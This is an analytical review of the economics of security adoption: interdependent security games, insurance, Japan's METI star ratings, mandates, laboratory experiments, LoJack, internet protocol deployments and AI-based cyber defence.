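Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee the best level of security spending, voluntary participation and no budget deficit all at once in every security game. One of their proofs uses a network in which one company, the hub, is connected to several others that have no links to each other.

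Suppose ten companies, including the hub, each expect to lose 1,000 if nobody spends anything. Every 100 that the hub spends cuts each company's expected loss by 63%. If the hub considers only its own costs, it spends about 230, and each company expects to lose 100. The companies' total cost is lowest if the hub spends about 461, which lowers each company's expected loss to 10.

The hub would need to be paid about 140 to agree to this. The other nine companies would gain 90 each, or 810 in all, so they could easily afford it. But if one of them refused to join, the hub and the remaining eight would still choose almost as much security, and the company that refused would expect to lose about 11 instead of 10. Each company is therefore willing to pay only about 1, and together they offer 10, which is 130 less than the hub needs.

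The obstacle is that a company can leave the scheme and still benefit from it. Naghizadeh and Liu note that suitable taxes could achieve all three aims if the scheme could exclude outsiders from its benefits, as is possible when allocating transmission power in a communication system.

Two well-known schemes are the *Pivotal* and *Externality* mechanisms. The Pivotal mechanism bases each user's tax on how that user's participation changes the other users' costs. Every user is willing to join, but the scheme may need outside money. The Externality mechanism, which resembles the scheme with proposals, always balances its budget, but some users may prefer to leave.

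In one set of simulations, where each user's own spending mattered most to its security, neither scheme ever worked. They came closest when users depended little on one another, which is also when there was least to gain from them. Both can succeed if a user that left would have to start spending on security because the others would stop spending and rely on it. Otherwise, a government that wants the best level of security may have to use compulsion or outside money.

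### When insurance encourages protection

An insurer can reward protection without a tax by charging protected customers less. In the running example, if no one else has adopted the technology, an insurer that covers every loss and makes no profit would charge an unprotected customer 550 and a protected one 500. The discount of 50 equals what protection is worth to a risk-neutral sole buyer.

The cautious agent described earlier values protection at about 45 if nobody else has it and 159 if everyone does. With full insurance, these values become 50 and 100. Insurance could therefore start adoption at a price of 47, when the agent's caution would otherwise prevent it. But it could also end full adoption at a price of 120, because insured agents no longer need protection for peace of mind.

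*Security Adoption and Influence of Cyber-insurance Market in Heterogeneous Networks* (Yang and Lui, 2017) studies cautious agents in a network with competing insurers. It finds that if insurers can observe whether agents are protected, insurance encourages adoption when initial security is poor and the protection is not very effective. Insurance is more likely to encourage adoption by agents with many connections.

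If the insurer cannot observe protection, it must charge everyone the same, and a fully insured agent gains nothing by paying for protection. The tendency of insured people to take less care is called *moral hazard*. Partial insurance preserves some of the incentive to buy protection. If insurance covered 80% of each loss in the example, protection would be worth about 10 to a sole buyer instead of 45. Yang and Lui find that, in these conditions, partial insurance can make agents better off but does not encourage them to adopt protection.

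A single large insurer has an additional reason to care about security because it pays for losses that its customers pass on to one another. La cites work by Hofmann showing that a monopoly insurer can be more efficient than competing insurers. *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* examines how such an insurer would act to maximise its profit.

#### A profit-maximising insurer

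Customers in the model differ in how much they dislike risk, how costly security effort is for them, and how accurately the insurer can assess their effort. A customer's loss is random. Its average and its variability depend on

the customer's own effort + w × the average effort of the population,

where w measures how interdependent the risks are. The insurer offers a contract with a basic premium, a discount based on its imperfect assessment of the customer's effort, and a share of losses that it will cover. Each customer then decides whether to sign and how much effort to make.

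The customers' choices have at least one mean-field equilibrium if effort has an upper limit and extra effort never becomes more productive as it increases. The proof that there is only one requires stronger conditions. Customers' characteristics must be spread smoothly, the contract must offer some discount and less than full cover, and

3w + E·C < 1.

Here E is the maximum effort and C is a constant, proportional to w, that limits how many customers join or leave when average effort changes. The condition ensures that a change in the average effort customers expect leads to a smaller change in the average they produce, so repeated adjustments converge on one point. It can hold only if w is less than one third.

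The simulations use stronger interdependence, with w = 1 in most cases. A numerical check still found only one equilibrium in each of those cases. With w = 2, many contracts had more than one equilibrium, and the insurer's profit from the same contract depended heavily on which one occurred. Most of these contracts lost money in the worst equilibrium.

More agents bought insurance when they disliked risk more or found effort more costly, and fewer did when the insurer's assessments were less accurate. Greater interdependence slightly reduced participation, because uninsured agents also benefited from other people's effort.

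The next table gives the most profitable single contract and the most profitable pair of contracts that the search found in one simulated population.

| | Premium | Share of losses covered | Share of population | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single contract** | 2.9 | 45% | 65% | 0.43 |
| **No insurance, when the single contract is on offer** | – | – | 35% | 0.85 |
| **Pair: cheaper contract** | 2.2 | 35% | 40% | 0.58 |
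| **Pair: more expensive contract** | 7.1 | 94% | 24% | 0 |
| **No insurance, when the pair is on offer** | – | – | 36% | 0.88 |

In this example, offering two contracts instead of one raised the insurer's profit by 15%, and adding a third raised it by less than 1% more. With two contracts, average effort across the population fell from 0.58 to 0.55, and buyers of the more expensive contract made no effort. The paper nevertheless argues that a menu of contracts can limit moral hazard and align customers' incentives.

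The discounts made little difference because a unit of effort cost each customer 2.2 and lowered the premium by at most 0.06. Because the assessments are inaccurate, a larger discount would make the premium less predictable, which cautious customers dislike. Better assessment increased both profit and effort, so an insurer has some reason to invest in it. But the most profitable contract still left customers less careful than they would have been without insurance.

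### Japan's star ratings

Certification can encourage adoption by making protection visible to customers. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) studies a plan by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to rate companies' cybersecurity. Attackers often reach large companies through small suppliers, and each large company has tended to send its suppliers its own security checklist. The scheme would replace these checklists with common standards and a public register.

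Ratings run from three stars to five. For three stars, a company declares that it has taken basic measures, and a security expert confirms this. Four stars require certification by an outside body. Five stars are for fields such as defence and critical infrastructure.

In Kanai and Matsuura's model, a company weighs the cost of a rating against lower losses from attacks and the business it would gain or keep. As the rating scheme spreads, customers who use it stop buying from unrated companies. The model's numbers are illustrative.

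By their formulas, a company left to itself would spend about 38,700 on security, while a three-star rating requires 60,000. The extra 21,300 lowers its expected losses by only about 10,800, so on security grounds alone the rating leaves it 10,500 worse off. But without a rating, the company would lose business worth 100,000 if every customer required one, so it joins once the scheme covers about 11% of the market.

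A fourth star costs another 15,000, lowers expected losses by about 1,700, and brings in at most 20,000 of extra business. It becomes worthwhile when the scheme covers about 66% of the market, and a fifth star becomes worthwhile at about 98%. Kanai and Matsuura describe the first step as investment for survival and the later ones as investment for growth.

Kanai and Matsuura find that making three-star certification cheaper can stop companies from going further, which they call the *checkbox compliance trap*. If the cost falls from 60,000 to 50,000, companies join when the scheme covers about 3% of the market, but they never move up to four stars because the extra cost of doing so has risen to 25,000.

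They model the lower cost as lower spending on security, whereas a real subsidy could leave the requirements unchanged. Under their formulas, a subsidy of 10,000 for three stars alone would still create the trap. The trap would disappear if companies with more stars received the same subsidy, because a fourth star would again cost an extra 15,000.

The model takes the scheme's coverage as given rather than calculating an equilibrium in which companies' decisions determine it. If all companies were identical and responded to current coverage, the scheme would fail if coverage were below 11% and spread if it were above. A government purchasing requirement could provide this initial coverage, and Kanai and Matsuura recommend combining such a requirement with subsidies.

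The later steps are less convincing. A company with four stars may win business from rivals with three, but this advantage would largely disappear if every company earned a fourth star.

Competition for business could also lead companies to spend too much on security. When the scheme covers the whole market, the model's companies choose five stars. They spend about 66,000 more than they otherwise would and lower their own expected losses by about 13,000. This is worthwhile for society only if each company's extra security saves others at least 53,000. The model does not include the harm that companies do to one another, so it cannot measure that saving.

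### Mandates

A mandate can move a population to full adoption and keep it there even when full adoption is not an equilibrium, as with partial protection at a price of 150. If the price later fell below 100, the government could repeal the mandate and everyone would keep their protection.

*Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap* points out that a mandate works only if the authority can monitor people accurately and credibly threaten to punish them. Suppose inspectors check 5% of agents each year. At a price of 150, an agent saves 50 by breaking the rule when everyone else obeys it, so the fine must exceed 1,000. When nobody else obeys, breaking the rule saves 100 and the fine must exceed 2,000, so enforcement has to be strictest at the beginning.

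Mandates are less useful for complete protection, where voluntary adoption already brings most of the benefit. Requiring everyone to buy such protection at a price of 300 would leave the average cost at 300, the same as without a mandate. If a device only diverts attacks to other people, a mandate would force everyone to pay for something that makes the population worse off.

#### Locking in a poor technology

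The US order for neutron machines planned after Lockerbie would have committed airlines to a product that could not reliably detect the bombs they feared. Even a mandate for a product that works can delay the adoption of a better one. In the earlier example with two technologies, users of A would replace it with B at a price of 50, but not if the law required them to keep paying for A. They could switch if the law instead specified how much risk a product must remove.

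#### Compliance without protection

A mandate may also lead companies to comply without becoming much safer. Kanai and Matsuura argue that legal requirements, such as those in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, can create the same trap as cheap three-star ratings. The threat of a penalty makes companies reach the required minimum but gives them no reason to go beyond it.

Some companies may not even meet the minimum in practice. If every company in the running example passed an inspection but 20% had protection that did not work, each of the others would still expect to lose about 129 a year. Official figures would show full adoption, so the cause of these losses might be hard to see.

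#### The burden on small firms

Small firms may have to spend nearly as much as large ones to meet a standard, although they have less to lose. Suppose a company in Kanai and Matsuura's model has a tenth of the usual business and losses at stake, but a three-star rating still costs 60,000. Even with lower losses from attacks, the rating would leave it about 39,000 worse off, while the business it could save is worth only 10,000. The company would rather lose all its customers who require a rating than get one, and a legal mandate might force it to close.

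Exempting small firms from a mandate would spare them the cost of protection but put others at risk, because attackers could still use the small firms to reach everyone else. The exempt firms would pose the same danger as the agents in the earlier example who could not afford protection, and here too the others might spend less by paying for the firms' protection than they would lose by leaving them unprotected.

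## Evidence from laboratories and from deployed security technologies

A one-off subsidy or a temporary mandate can have lasting effects only if the same population can sustain two levels of protection at the same price. On a simpler account, how much security people buy depends only on its price, rising when the price falls and falling when it rises.

Under partial protection, the theory makes three predictions that the simpler account does not. There are two stable outcomes at the same price, and the starting point determines which one occurs. Adoption jumps suddenly once the price falls far enough, and it survives a later price rise. Under complete protection, the theory predicts none of these effects, so a smooth adoption curve doesn't refute it. A test needs a case in which investments are complements, and researchers can be sure of that only when they design the game themselves.

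### Groups that could reach the better equilibrium

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, gave 95 students at the University of Colorado a game with the two equilibria that Kunreuther and Heal had derived. In each round, a player received 30 cents and could lose 24 of them. The player could pay 4 cents for protection, which lowered the chance of the loss.

In a group of seven, an unprotected player had a 40% chance of a loss if nobody else bought protection, and each other player who bought it lowered that chance by 2 percentage points. A protected player had a 38% chance if nobody else bought protection, and each other buyer lowered it by 5 points. Other people's protection therefore helped protected players more than unprotected ones, which is Lelarge's condition for complementarity. Protection was worth about half a cent to a sole buyer and 4.8 cents to each player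 if everyone bought it.

Some groups played this baseline game, and others played with one of two subsidies. The first subsidy halved the price for everyone. The second in effect gave two of the seven players free protection, while the other five faced the full price. The next table compares what the game's numbers imply with what people did in the first fifteen rounds.

| | Price (cents) | Value to a sole buyer (cents) | Others who must buy before it pays | Share of choices that were to buy |
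|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No subsidy** | 4 | 0.5 | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| **Half price for all** | 2 | 0.5 | 3 of 6 | 63% |
| **Free for two players** | 4 | 1.9 | 3 of the remaining 4 | 43% |

Players bought more when fewer other buyers were needed, as the theory would suggest. But all the players in a group made the same choice in only about 3% of rounds, and the groups did not seem to be moving towards either equilibrium.

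The averages are hard to reconcile with players choosing best responses. Without a subsidy, a typical player had about two other buyers in the group, which made protection worth roughly 2 cents, but players still bought it for 4 cents in more than a third of choices. At half price, a typical player had nearly four other buyers, which made protection worth about 3 cents, but players declined to buy it for 2 cents in more than a third of choices.

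Players seem to have responded to luck. Those who went without protection and suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it in the next round than those who went without it and had no loss. They were no more likely to buy after a round in which buying would have been the best response. This behavior does not fit well with the myopic learning that Adlakha and Johari assume, in which agents observe the others and respond to what they see.

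Part of the difficulty was the gamble itself. Shafran had ten of the groups play a second game with the same expected payoffs, but with both options free, so that players only had to pick the one with the lower chance of a loss. All players made the same choice in only 10 of 100 rounds of this simpler game, and not always the choice that led to the better equilibrium. When the groups went back to the original game, all players made the same choice in 4 of 100 rounds.

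Halving the price produced 50 acts of protection per dollar of subsidy, about the same as the 52 from giving two players free protection, if their own protection is counted. Shafran had hoped that the free protection would lead unsubsidised players to buy protection, but found only a small effect that may have been due to chance.

This result is weaker evidence against tipping than it appears. With two players protected, protection was worth 1.9 cents to the next buyer but cost 4 cents. A critical coalition in this game has five members, so the theory does not predict that two would be enough. Halving the price did not remove the equilibrium without protection either, because that would have required a price below half a cent. No group began with a subsidy and then lost it, so the experiment did not test whether adoption would jump or persist.

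### Seeing others go first

Groups coordinate better on investing in security when their members can see one another's decisions. *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007) also used a game with a high-security and a low-security equilibrium. Players often failed to coordinate on investing when they chose at the same time, but they did better when each could decide when to move. In a version with groups of four, players saw one another's decisions immediately.

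This bears on the question of how investment gets started when parties decide one after another, which Kunreuther and Heal raised at the end of their 2002 working paper. An early investor in a sequential game lowers the others' risk and also removes their doubt about what it will do, so each later player has fewer players' choices to guess.

Hess and colleagues also found more coordinated investment when the largest single threat to each player was one they could prevent by investing. They relate success in coordinating to the *basin of attraction* of the secure equilibrium, the set of starting points from which players would move towards it. In the running example, that set is every adoption share above the critical mass. Their result is the closest these experiments come to supporting the idea of a critical mass.

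Doubt about whether others will cooperate also affects behavior in related games. *Reducing strategic uncertainty increases group protection in collective risk social dilemmas* (Steimanis, Struwe and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of this doubt from that of selfishness and found that groups protected themselves more when the doubt was removed. In the pilot of a weakest-link game reported in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang), players experimented a little with their settings but rarely converged.

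### When losses are certain and when they are a gamble

In other experiments, the price was in the wider range where the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. For *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007) recruited 520 people, mostly undergraduates, who played in pairs for ten rounds and then changed partners.

Protection cost 12 units of play money. In one version, losses were certain. If only one player declined protection, both lost 10, and if both declined, both lost 16. In the other versions, each player who declined created a 20%, 40% or 60% chance that both would suffer a loss. The researchers set the size of that loss to keep average losses close to those in the certain version.

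When losses were certain, players invested 57% of the time. When losses were uncertain, they invested 31% of the time if they could see what their partner had chosen and 35% if they learned only the outcomes. With practice, investment rose slightly in the certain version and fell slightly in the uncertain ones. Real security losses are usually uncertain, so cooperation in games with certain payoffs is a poor guide to how people invest in real security.

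Part of the reason seems to have been that players who took the risk and escaped a loss saw less need to change. After a round in which neither player had invested, suffering the loss raised a player's odds of investing in the next round by about half.

#### A pattern that looks like two equilibria

Pairs tended to repeat their choices. When players could see each other's choices, a player invested 88% of the time after a round in which both had invested, but only 8% of the time after a round in which neither had. From these figures alone, one might well conclude that the game had a good and a bad equilibrium and that a pair's history determined which one it reached.

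But a single round of this game has only one equilibrium, in which nobody invests, so the persistence had other sources. Kunreuther and colleagues estimate that having invested in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of investing by nearly eight, with the partner's behaviour held fixed. That resembles the status-quo inertia that Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues assume. Players also differed greatly in their willingness to invest, so a pair in which both had invested was likely to contain two willing investors. Finally, players rewarded partners who cooperated.

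The effect of a partner's investment depended on whether the player could see it. When losses were certain, a partner's investment multiplied a player's odds of investing by about four. When losses were uncertain, it multiplied them by 2.4 if the game displayed the partner's choice, and made almost no difference if the player had to infer the choice from the losses. Much computer protection is invisible to outsiders, so this mutual encouragement may be largely missing in computer security.

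#### Decisions by groups

Companies buy most baggage scanners and network defences, and they usually decide in groups. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther had 202 people play an interdependent security game, either alone or in teams of three that decided jointly. Protection cost 45 and a loss was 100, with a direct risk of 40% and a contamination risk of 20%. Each side would pay 45 if both invested and expect to lose 52 if neither did, but an unprotected side with a protected partner would expect to lose only 40.

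| | Losses certain | Losses a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | 78% invested | 22% invested |
| **Teams of three** | 32% invested | 52% invested |

Uncertainty made individuals much less cooperative but made teams more cooperative. Gong and colleagues suggest that team members want to avoid guilt and blame if a loss occurs, and that the selfish strategy is harder to argue for when its result is uncertain, though they acknowledge that their data cannot confirm this. Only 16 teams played the version without uncertainty and 30 the version with it, so the exact rates should be given little weight. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that boards and security departments behave like students playing alone.

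Losses were also much more likely in all these games than they are with most real threats. Players faced them in a large share of rounds and could learn from them within minutes. Kunreuther and colleagues had not tested very unlikely but severe losses, such as an airline bombing, but they point to evidence that people facing such a loss often behave as if it will not happen to them.

### Free-riding in a small network

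Few experiments have examined protection that can also substitute for the neighbours' own. Cerrone, Feri and colleagues (2025), in *Can the decoy effect increase cooperation in networks?*, placed 288 participants in networks of six, where each had one, two or three neighbours. Each participant held 150 units of play money and could lose 100. Protection cost 32 units and lowered the buyer's own risk by 10 percentage points for each neighbour.

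In some rounds, purchases had no effect on anyone else. In others, each purchase also lowered every other member's risk by 5 points, and each unprotected neighbour's risk by a further 10. A participant whose neighbours had all bought protection then gained nothing by buying it too, so investments were substitutes. Even a participant with three unprotected neighbours gained only 30 on average from protection that cost 32, although the purchase was worth another 55 to the rest of the network.

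Participants still bought protection about 46% of the time in the first ten rounds, whether or not their purchases helped others. In the second ten, the rate stayed at 46% in games where purchases helped others but rose to 63% in games where they did not.

The 17-point gap is consistent with free-riding but does not measure it cleanly. Participants played ten rounds with spillovers and ten without, some in one order and some in the other. The order affected the rate without spillovers but not the rate with them. Playing the first game may have changed how people saw the second.

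The experiment was designed mainly to test a *decoy*, an option that nobody should choose but that makes another option look better. The decoy was a second form of protection that cost 42 and worked less well. In the games with spillovers, adding it raised the share of choices to buy protection of either kind from 46% to 54%, though 9% of all choices were for the decoy itself.

Cerrone and colleagues write that the decoy made people more likely to choose the better product in the first round, but in their figures for the networks with spillovers, the share choosing it fell from 57% to 43%. The statistical support for the overall increase is also modest. If the increase is real, though, the range of products on sale can shift adoption by several percentage points even when the price, risk and quality of the original product stay the same, which none of the models in the earlier sections would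 predict.

### A hidden device and a known one

The best evidence outside the laboratory about who benefits from protection comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars. Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that car theft fell sharply in the centres of American cities as LoJack spread, while other crimes changed little. They estimated that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of one more device was about fifteen times its cost.

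If the buyer's share of that benefit was less than a tenth, as in the estimate quoted earlier, the owner's gain was at most one and a half times the cost, and in safer places it may well have been less than the cost. Many owners would then be right to decline the device, even though society would gain greatly if they bought it. This is strong evidence of an externality but not of two equilibria, because purchases of a hidden device are probably substitutes.

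The benefit to other owners depends on thieves not knowing which cars are protected. In Mexico, Ford fitted LoJack to certain new models in some states but not in others. The transmitter was still hidden, but a thief could tell from the model and the state whether a car had one. The economist Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found that thefts of the protected cars fell by roughly half. Some of that theft moved to the same models in nearby states that the system did not cover.

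The same device therefore helped other car owners in one country and harmed some in the other, Mexico, where thieves could better infer whether a particular car had it. There, the hidden transmitter worked much like a visible burglar alarm, which people may even buy too much of.

Displacement can also mislead researchers. Suppose a device prevents 100 thefts in one state but 20 of them reappear in a similar state next door, so the true reduction is 80. A study that used the second state as its comparison group would estimate a reduction of 120, because it would count the displaced thefts twice. A study confined to the first state would estimate 100. A study can measure the true reduction only if it also counts thefts in the places where they are likely to move.

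Ford chose which cars would have the device, so differences in theft do not simply reflect which owners were careful enough to buy one. For the same reason, the Mexican case provides no evidence on whether one owner's purchase encourages another's.

### Three internet deployments

Internet security offers longer adoption histories, but the people whom the technology protects have seldom made the decision. The next table compares three cases.

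| | What it does | Adoption | What a lone adopter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web encryption** | Stops outsiders from reading or altering traffic between a site and its visitors | 58% of page loads in June 2017, 81% in February 2020 | Protection for its own visitors |
| **Route-origin validation** | Lets networks reject false claims to other networks' addresses | Records covered half of routes under the older address system, IPv4, by May 2024 | Little from publishing a record unless others check it |
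| **Post-quantum key exchange** | Protects traffic from being recorded now and decrypted by a future quantum computer | Over half of human web traffic reaching Cloudflare by October 2025 | Nothing until the other end supports it |

The figures for web encryption come from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that opened to the public in December 2015. It automatically issued free certificates, which sites need for encryption. This reduced the price and effort for sites, which had often paid for certificates and renewed them by hand. Sponsors covered much of the cost, and sites and their visitors benefited.

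A website could adopt encryption without waiting for other sites, because browsers already supported it. The earlier sections imply that such a technology needs no critical mass. But large companies also switched many sites at once. WordPress.com turned on encryption for the sites it hosted in April 2016. In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labeling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

The warning may have created a complementarity that the technology itself lacked. If most pages were unencrypted, people would learn to ignore a warning that appeared on all of them. Once most were encrypted, the browser could warn about only the rest, and each site that switched made the others look more unusual. Similarly, an industry standard becomes harder to ignore as more firms follow it. This account of the later growth is plausible, but falling costs and decisions by hosting companies could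 have produced the same curve.

Route-origin validation requires some networks to publish records of who may announce their addresses, and others to check announcements against those records and reject false ones. A record protects nobody unless other networks check it, and checking achieves little when few records exist, so the theory would predict a slow start. However, a few large carriers that check routes can make records worthwhile for thousands of smaller networks. The figure in the table, from a monitor run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts only records, not the networks that reject false routes. It therefore overstates protection in the same way as a count of companies that have passed an inspection.

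Post-quantum key exchange spread quickly, although it seems the hardest of the three to start, since a browser that supports it gains nothing when it connects to a website that does not. Google turned it on by default in the desktop version of Chrome in April 2024, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, supported it for those sites. Most users and site owners never decided whether to adopt it. The companies paid for the engineering, and the exchange needed little extra computing.

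In the models, these firms would be large agents that could each move a substantial part of the population, like the company with 20% of the machines in the running example. The case shows that strong complementarity need not delay adoption when a few firms can act for everyone, but it is very little evidence of what millions of separate owners would have done.

### What adoption figures can and cannot identify

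An adoption curve alone rarely shows whether one party's choice affected another's. In the running example at a price of 45, unprotected agents buy whenever they reconsider. They would do the same if they had no effect on one another and protection were always worth 50 to each of them, so the curve would be the same.

If the price rose to 80 after everyone had bought, the interdependent population would keep its protection and the other would drop it. Few deployments provide this test, because sellers and governments seldom restore an old price once a technology has spread. When they do, owners may keep a product merely because they have already paid for it. The test works best for a service with a yearly fee and no switching cost.

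Clusters of adopters are no better as evidence. Neighbouring companies may adopt together because each makes protection more valuable to the next, but also because they have the same supplier, obey the same regulator or read about the same attack. The last explanation is a serious possibility because players in two of the laboratory experiments became more likely to buy protection after a loss. A large public breach or a browser update could cause a sudden jump in adoption even if there were no critical mass.

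The contamination risk q is especially hard to measure. In the running example with no adoption, 55% of unprotected agents suffer a loss in a year, and 50% of the first few to buy protection would too. The product stops every direct loss, and contamination causes all the losses that remain. But a product that stopped only one-eleventh of a direct risk of 55%, in a population with no contamination, would give the same two figures, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the product barely works.

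To tell whether protected agents suffer losses because of contamination from their contacts or because the product is weak, researchers would have to compare protected agents whose contacts are also protected with those whose contacts are not. The first group will suffer fewer losses if contamination is the problem, while both groups will do equally badly if the product is weak. Companies that choose secure partners may be more careful in other ways too, so the comparison is convincing only if something other than the companies' own caution determined which partners had protection. A supplier would come close to meeting this condition by introducing a product region by region, in an order unrelated to risk.

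## AI-based defence as the new technology

Many organisations now use AI to search software for flaws, write repairs and detect intruders. These tools can do work that used to take scarce specialists many hours, so they look like the cheaper and better technology of the earlier sections. However, AI puts three assumptions of the adoption model in doubt: that anyone can buy protection at the going price, that attackers do not improve, and that one agent's protection fails independently of another's.

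### Who can get it

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of the organisations it surveyed use AI for cybersecurity. The most common uses are detecting phishing (52%), responding to intrusions and anomalies (46%) and analysing user behaviour (40%). The survey counts an organisation that uses AI only to filter its email the same as one that uses it to repair its software, so the 77% figure is a poor measure of how much protection each has.

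Companies with higher revenue use these tools more than small companies, governments and charities do. Price is only part of the reason, as 54% of respondents named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for security. Among small organisations, 46% reported a lack of cybersecurity expertise, compared with 29% of large ones. Adopting the same tool therefore costs a small organisation more, because it must also find someone to run it.

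The World Economic Forum's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026) reports that organisations that use AI extensively save up to $1.9 million per breach and that their breaches are about 80 days shorter. These organisations probably also have larger security teams, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

Access to the strongest models is restricted. Anthropic's Mythos can find, exploit and repair software flaws with little human help. Surnow reports in *Who Pays?*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that only about 50 critical-infrastructure organisations could use it in the first two months. Anthropic then expanded access to about 200 organisations, still mostly large multinationals, on the grounds that they were important and already had strong security. It also offers the public a counterpart with strict safeguards.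 According to Surnow, prominent cybersecurity researchers have complained that such safeguards make public models almost useless.

Cutting the price of the restricted model has no effect on organisations that are not approved to use it. Approved organisations can do the most to protect others, but if their defences are already strong, the model reduces their own risk by less.

Organisations without access still benefit when someone else finds a flaw in software they also use, but only if they install the patch. Surnow cites Anthropic's report that users of Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of its release. She also reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A small firm that takes a month to install patches may therefore be in more danger after a flaw is discovered than before. Surnow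 suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties scan such firms' systems for them, which would spare the firms the approval process and the search for staff.

### Supporting a few committed defenders

*Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a small group with strong AI defences can improve a whole population's security. The model has 100 defenders, who choose strong or weak defence, and 100 potential attackers, who choose whether to attack. Members of each population tend to copy others who are doing better. A few committed defenders, such as government bodies or regulated suppliers, always use strong defence.

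Without committed defenders, the population drifts towards weak defence and frequent attacks. When there are a few committed defenders, others copy them, but strong defence remains unstable because it costs more. If a subsidy covers the committed defenders' entire cost, about six of them are enough to make strong defence stable. The next table gives averages over 10,000 games with randomly chosen costs and benefits.

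| Committed defenders | Use of strong defence | Rate of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 13.4% |
| Six, without subsidy | 81% | 10.8% |
| Six, with subsidy | 99.8% | 8.8% |
| All 100, without subsidy | 100% | 9.1% |

Even near-universal strong defence prevents only about a third of successful attacks, and the results vary widely from game to game.

The six subsidised defenders resemble a critical coalition, but they encourage others to adopt strong defence by example, not by reducing the risk of contamination, which the model leaves out. In the main version, strong defence costs 0.41, and an unsubsidised defender under attack does 0.022 worse with it than with weak defence. But defenders compare the average results of the groups using strong and weak defence, and the subsidy raises the average for strong defence. At least six subsidies are needed to reverse the comparison,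 since six subsidies of 0.41, spread over 100 defenders, raise that average by 0.025.

Ordinary defenders who copy the subsidised ones still pay the full cost. If they calculated their own best response, they would keep the weak defence. The result therefore depends on ordinary defenders wrongly believing that they would do as well without the subsidy.

Bashir and colleagues also report that a subsidy for ten committed defenders raises defenders' average welfare from 0.274 to 0.315. The increase of 0.041 exactly equals the subsidy per defender, and the calculation does not subtract what the subsidy costs the government.

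The paper's numbers suggest a cheaper policy, which is to pay 38 of the 100 defenders slightly more than 0.022 each to adopt strong defence. This would cost about 0.84 in total, compared with 2.46 for covering six defenders' full costs. Attacking a strongly defended target loses money in the model, so if attackers choose targets at random, attacks stop being profitable once 38 defenders have strong defence. Nobody would have to misjudge anything, though the other 62 defenders would free-ride on the 38.

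The outcome may also depend on who interacts with whom. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models agents that can each both attack and defend. When everyone interacts with everyone else, attack and defence coexist over a wide range of conditions. When agents on a grid interact only with their four neighbours, defenders form clusters and attacks die out much more often. A population average would miss these clusters. However, most companies do not attack their neighbours, so the grid illustrates the limits of averaging better than it represents real networks.

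### When attackers use AI too

The price of protection may fall while the risk of attack grows. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicted that attackers would gain first, because defenders with few resources would struggle to use AI and even well-resourced ones would need time. It also predicted that the advantage would shift towards defenders in the longer run, as they found and repaired more flaws automatically.

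A simple condition from the grid study shows how much defence has to improve to keep up. An attack on a defended target is unprofitable if

share of attacks that succeed < cost of an attack ÷ gain from a successful attack.

If an attack costs a fifth of what a successful one earns, defences must stop more than 80% of attacks to make attacking unprofitable. If AI halves the attacker's cost, they must stop more than 90%, which means halving the share that gets through.

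In the running example, suppose attackers' AI doubles both the direct risk, from 10% to 20%, and the average number of threats that unprotected agents pass on. If nobody has protection, an agent's chance of escaping contamination then falls from one half to one quarter.

| | Value of partial protection to a sole buyer | Value if everyone has it | Expected loss if nobody has it |
|---|---|---|---|
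| **Before attackers use AI** | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| **After, if protection still stops all direct losses** | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| **After, if protection stops only half of them** | 25 | 50 | 800 |

In the second row, the greater danger does not increase the incentive to be the first buyer because, although there are more direct losses to prevent, contamination more often makes preventing them pointless. At a price of 60, an unprotected population stays unprotected and loses 800 per agent instead of 550. However, the critical mass falls from 26% to 13%, so the population becomes easier to tip into adoption.

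In the third row, attackers have also learned to get around the product. At a price of 60, full adoption is no longer an equilibrium, so even a population that already had protection would give it up.

#### The adversarial discount

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this erosion of defences. One attacker and one defender each choose how much to invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens attacks and makes the defender's tools less effective. The second effect grows with the amount of defence in place, because the attacker has more to gain from getting around it. Each further unit of defensive AI therefore tends to be less effective relative to a unit of offensive AI.

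Large organisations have many points to defend, such as email, cloud accounts and employees' devices. Suppose a fixed capacity for analysing warnings has to cover N of them. Before either side has invested, the effect of a unit of offensive AI relative to a unit of defensive AI is

R = (A/D) · N / [1 + g(N − 1)].

Here A/D is the same ratio for a single point, and g, between 0 and 1, measures how much a warning at one point helps the defender at the others. If R is above 1, the attacker has the advantage.

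Suppose A/D is 0.5. With ten points and no sharing of warnings, R is 5. If g is 0.5, R falls to about 0.9, and if g is 1, it falls to 0.5, as if there were only one point to defend. Sharing warnings well can therefore matter more than buying better tools. But this result depends on the assumption that capacity is fixed. If automated analysis could cover any number of points equally well, extra points would not put the defender at a disadvantage even with no sharing.

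The formal model has a single defender, so it does not determine how many organisations would adopt a technology. Bono then argues informally about a population of defenders facing an attacker who chooses the most profitable target. Each defender's spending then diverts attacks to others, so defenders overspend on their own protection. They also share too little information about attacks, because most of the benefit goes to others. He acknowledges that he has not derived these outcomes as an equilibrium among many defenders.

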